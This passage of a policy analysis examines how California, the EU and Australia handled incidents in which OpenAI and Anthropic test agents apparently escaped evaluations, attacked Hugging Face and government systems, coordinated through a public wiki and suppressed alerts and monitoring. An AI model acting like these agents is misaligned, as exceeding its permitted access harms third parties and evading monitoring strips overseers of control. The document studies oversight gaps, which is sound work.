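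The state office that receives the reports took OpenAI's side. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". His testimony does not bind a court, and the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), does not make clear which threshold he meant. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied by listing the thresholds for computing power, money, casualties and damage, but neither she nor Snow mentioned deception. When she asked whether the office had received any reports through its new portal, Snow said it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number.

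Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information. Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires little more than the date and a short summary, which is less than OpenAI published voluntarily. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws will have the same gap.

### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, though the Commission could not enforce it with fines until August. The Commission had not ruled on whether the duty covered the attack, so the table below is again an interpretation of the Act.

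| Condition | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| The company provides a model with systemic risk on the EU market | Appears met for the released model, but not for the unreleased one |
| The AI Act covers what happened during the test | Disputed |
| The event was a "serious incident" | Unclear under the Act, more likely under the code of practice |
| The provider reported without undue delay | Appears met |

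The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagreed. The official said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

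The official's reading makes practical sense, because otherwise a developer's most dangerous models would be exempt when they did the most damage. But the Act's text gives that reading limited support. It defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission has a better case for the released model than for the unreleased one.

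Article 3 counts four outcomes as serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack might count as a breach of fundamental rights obligations if the agents reached personal data. OpenAI's John Lindsay told the California hearing that the company had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face's customer data, which does not rule out some access. OpenAI has also signed the voluntary code, whose category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better than the outcomes in Article 3 do.

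According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), officials said that OpenAI notified the European Commission before telling the public, as did Anthropic, which had found three similar cases of its own. California's emergency office probably had no right to demand such a notification on the same facts.

### Who had to tell Australia

No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the personal information, which here was the government, and the agent apparently read only statistics. Laws of this kind are written for criminal intruders, who would never report themselves, but this intruder was a well-known company with records of what its agents had done.

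Foreign law did not fill the gap. Nobody was injured, so SB 53 would apply only if the agent's conduct met the same uncertain test of deception. Even then, it would require OpenAI to report to an office in California, but not to warn the organisation whose computers its model had entered. The Commission claims authority over escaped models based on their effects in the EU market, which does not include an Australian government portal.

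OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he also said OpenAI had been trying to set a standard for its voluntary notices. The company had sent its email to a publicly listed address at least ten days after its discovery. After OpenAI began monitoring training runs in real time, it told the New South Wales government about a later case involving the state within 48 hours.

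Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays by the government too. A law requiring developers to give notice would therefore also have to name an office to read the notices and act on them. The government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

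### What authorities demanded, and what they could stop

On 29 August the Commission's AI Office used its new powers for the first time, sending providers legally binding requests for information about safety, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers risk a fine if their answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model.

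On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained the questions to reporters in Lisbon. She said companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the Commission could also open investigations but announced no finding against either company.

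An official confirmed to Reuters that the US FTC is examining the whole AI industry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

California went furthest when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*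 (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

The lawsuit is good evidence for the general-law view, since the toughest American response so far does not depend on an AI statute. But Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and the penalties might be small. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) gives a figure of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each customer OpenAI misled.

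None of these authorities stopped a test or a training run. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but a recall does not affect a model that has never left the company. A California judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests if Bonta wins or obtains an early injunction. Until then, the developer decides whether to stop.

### Voluntary measures and their withdrawal

Developers stopped some of their work. Lindsay told California legislators that OpenAI had halted the evaluations involved and redesigned its test environment. Anthropic's Kyla Guru said the company was running only tests without open internet access. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

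A broader pause followed in September. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These pauses went well beyond what the law required and probably cost the company a good deal. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

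Outside evaluators could provide a check on such decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An evaluator present during a test could notice a problem long before the annual audits Illinois will require from 2028 would find it. However, the company can limit what the evaluators see or end the arrangement.

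On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories agree to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord*, 2026). The accord covers companies across the country and adds an outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

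In September, the legislators who wrote the frontier laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on developers to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. They said the pact should not replace legislation.

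A company can easily withdraw a safety promise, as Anthropic has shown. Its safety policy used to commit it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under a new version, effective 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for the change, because a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, but a promise to pause matters most when companies are competing. SB 53 would let a company make the same change to its published framework.

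Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Companies can pause without having promised to, but regulators cannot count on them to do so. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute has warned that many frontier developers are quietly retreating from safety commitments.

A state can make some promises harder to abandon. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the terms, citing Politico. Few companies need such a significant approval from a state government. The lawsuit instead treats a false statement about safety as deception of customers. That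 approach can punish a company that breaks a promise while still advertising it, but not one that openly withdraws the promise.

SB 53 also makes a developer's own framework enforceable, and a dispute over this arose within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied the accusation. Because developers write their own frameworks, any such case will partly concern what the developer meant.

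### Does fairness and privacy enforcement build useful capacity?

One argument for broad AI legislation is that governments learn to supervise frontier developers by first enforcing rules on fairness and privacy. They hire investigators, write procedures and win cases that establish their powers. If that is right, the many laws on familiar harms also contribute to oversight of catastrophic risk.

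California's lawsuit supports this. One of the lawyers supervising it, Stacey Schesser, worked for years on the state's consumer privacy cases, and her office already knew how to subpoena a technology company and contest a weak reply. New York has put its new frontier office in the Department of Financial Services, which since 2017 has required banks and insurers to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. In Brussels, the AI Office sent the same kind of request to leading developers about safety and to more than 30 companies about copyright and the training-data summaries they had failed to publish. The copyright and training-data inquiries are easier, and they give officials practice in setting deadlines and judging whether an answer is complete.

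These examples are mostly about legal skill, but frontier oversight also needs technical skill that fairness and privacy work seldom teaches. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to investigate the network side of the Hugging Face attack, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Lindsay said they had billions of agent actions to examine. Information Age reports that by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search its records for other incidents. Experience calculating impact ratios for a hiring tool would be of little use in that work.

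The argument also assumes that agencies enforce the older rules well. New York City's staff missed most of the problems that the state comptroller found in bias audits, and Colorado funded two days of work a week for its whole AI act. An agency too small to enforce its existing rules has no spare capacity to oversee frontier systems. California sends SB 53 reports to an emergency office with a cybersecurity centre rather than to its privacy agency.

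Laws that depend on the same legal principles can also fail together. Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj explains that the company says the law forces it to disclose trade secrets and violates free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear an appeal ruling could undermine disclosure duties nationwide, possibly including SB 53's requirement to publish frameworks. A defeat over training data could therefore hurt frontier regulators more than California's experience with the training data law had helped them.

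On balance, the argument is sound for lawsuits after an incident but much weaker for prevention. To judge whether a test environment is safe, a government has to hire people who could build one, or pay outside specialists who do not depend on the developer for income.

### How far regulators depend on developers' accounts

The other claim is that weak duties to explain AI systems leave regulators dependent on what developers tell them. Regulators do depend on developers for information. Australia learned about Medicare from OpenAI's email, and Snow acknowledged that California knew about the incidents through voluntary disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

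It is less clear that better explanations would have helped. Arnold and Llerena list what officials still needed to know about the Hugging Face attack: how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents received, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. Logs, emails and security plans could answer nearly all of these questions, even if nobody understood the models' internal workings. The main obstacle was the lack of access to records, and a duty to explain outputs would not provide that access.

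Explanations matter for judging deception, on which SB 53's fourth category depends. At the California hearing, Guru said that Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems "believing that they were still inside this evaluation exercise". Later she said that Claude had "realized" it had internet access, although it had been told it had none. Both statements could be true, but a model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise is less worrying than one that recognises a real company and attacks it anyway. Legislators could not check which had happened.

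Experts disagree about OpenAI's agents for a similar reason. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objecting to the phrase "loss of human control". She argued that people were mistaking a faulty reward on a task OpenAI had set for autonomy. METR and Redwood could examine the agents' written reasoning because OpenAI invited them, though such text does not always reflect what produced the behaviour.

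Regulators also have sources besides the developer. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Four outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard between May and July. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission could compare these findings with the incident report it received from OpenAI. But outsiders see only what reaches their own systems or a public page, so they could not have discovered an incident that stayed inside OpenAI.

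Developers may not know what happened either. California alleges that OpenAI noticed it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, and Virkkunen said companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A stricter duty to explain would help little here, because a company cannot explain an incident it has not noticed.

Duties to monitor agents and keep records would address the dependence more directly. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation for attacks on third parties, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would cover the stage at which the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the developer would still do the monitoring, and in October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts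 and disable monitoring. An inspector would therefore need logs that the agents cannot alter and the legal right to read them without the developer's invitation.
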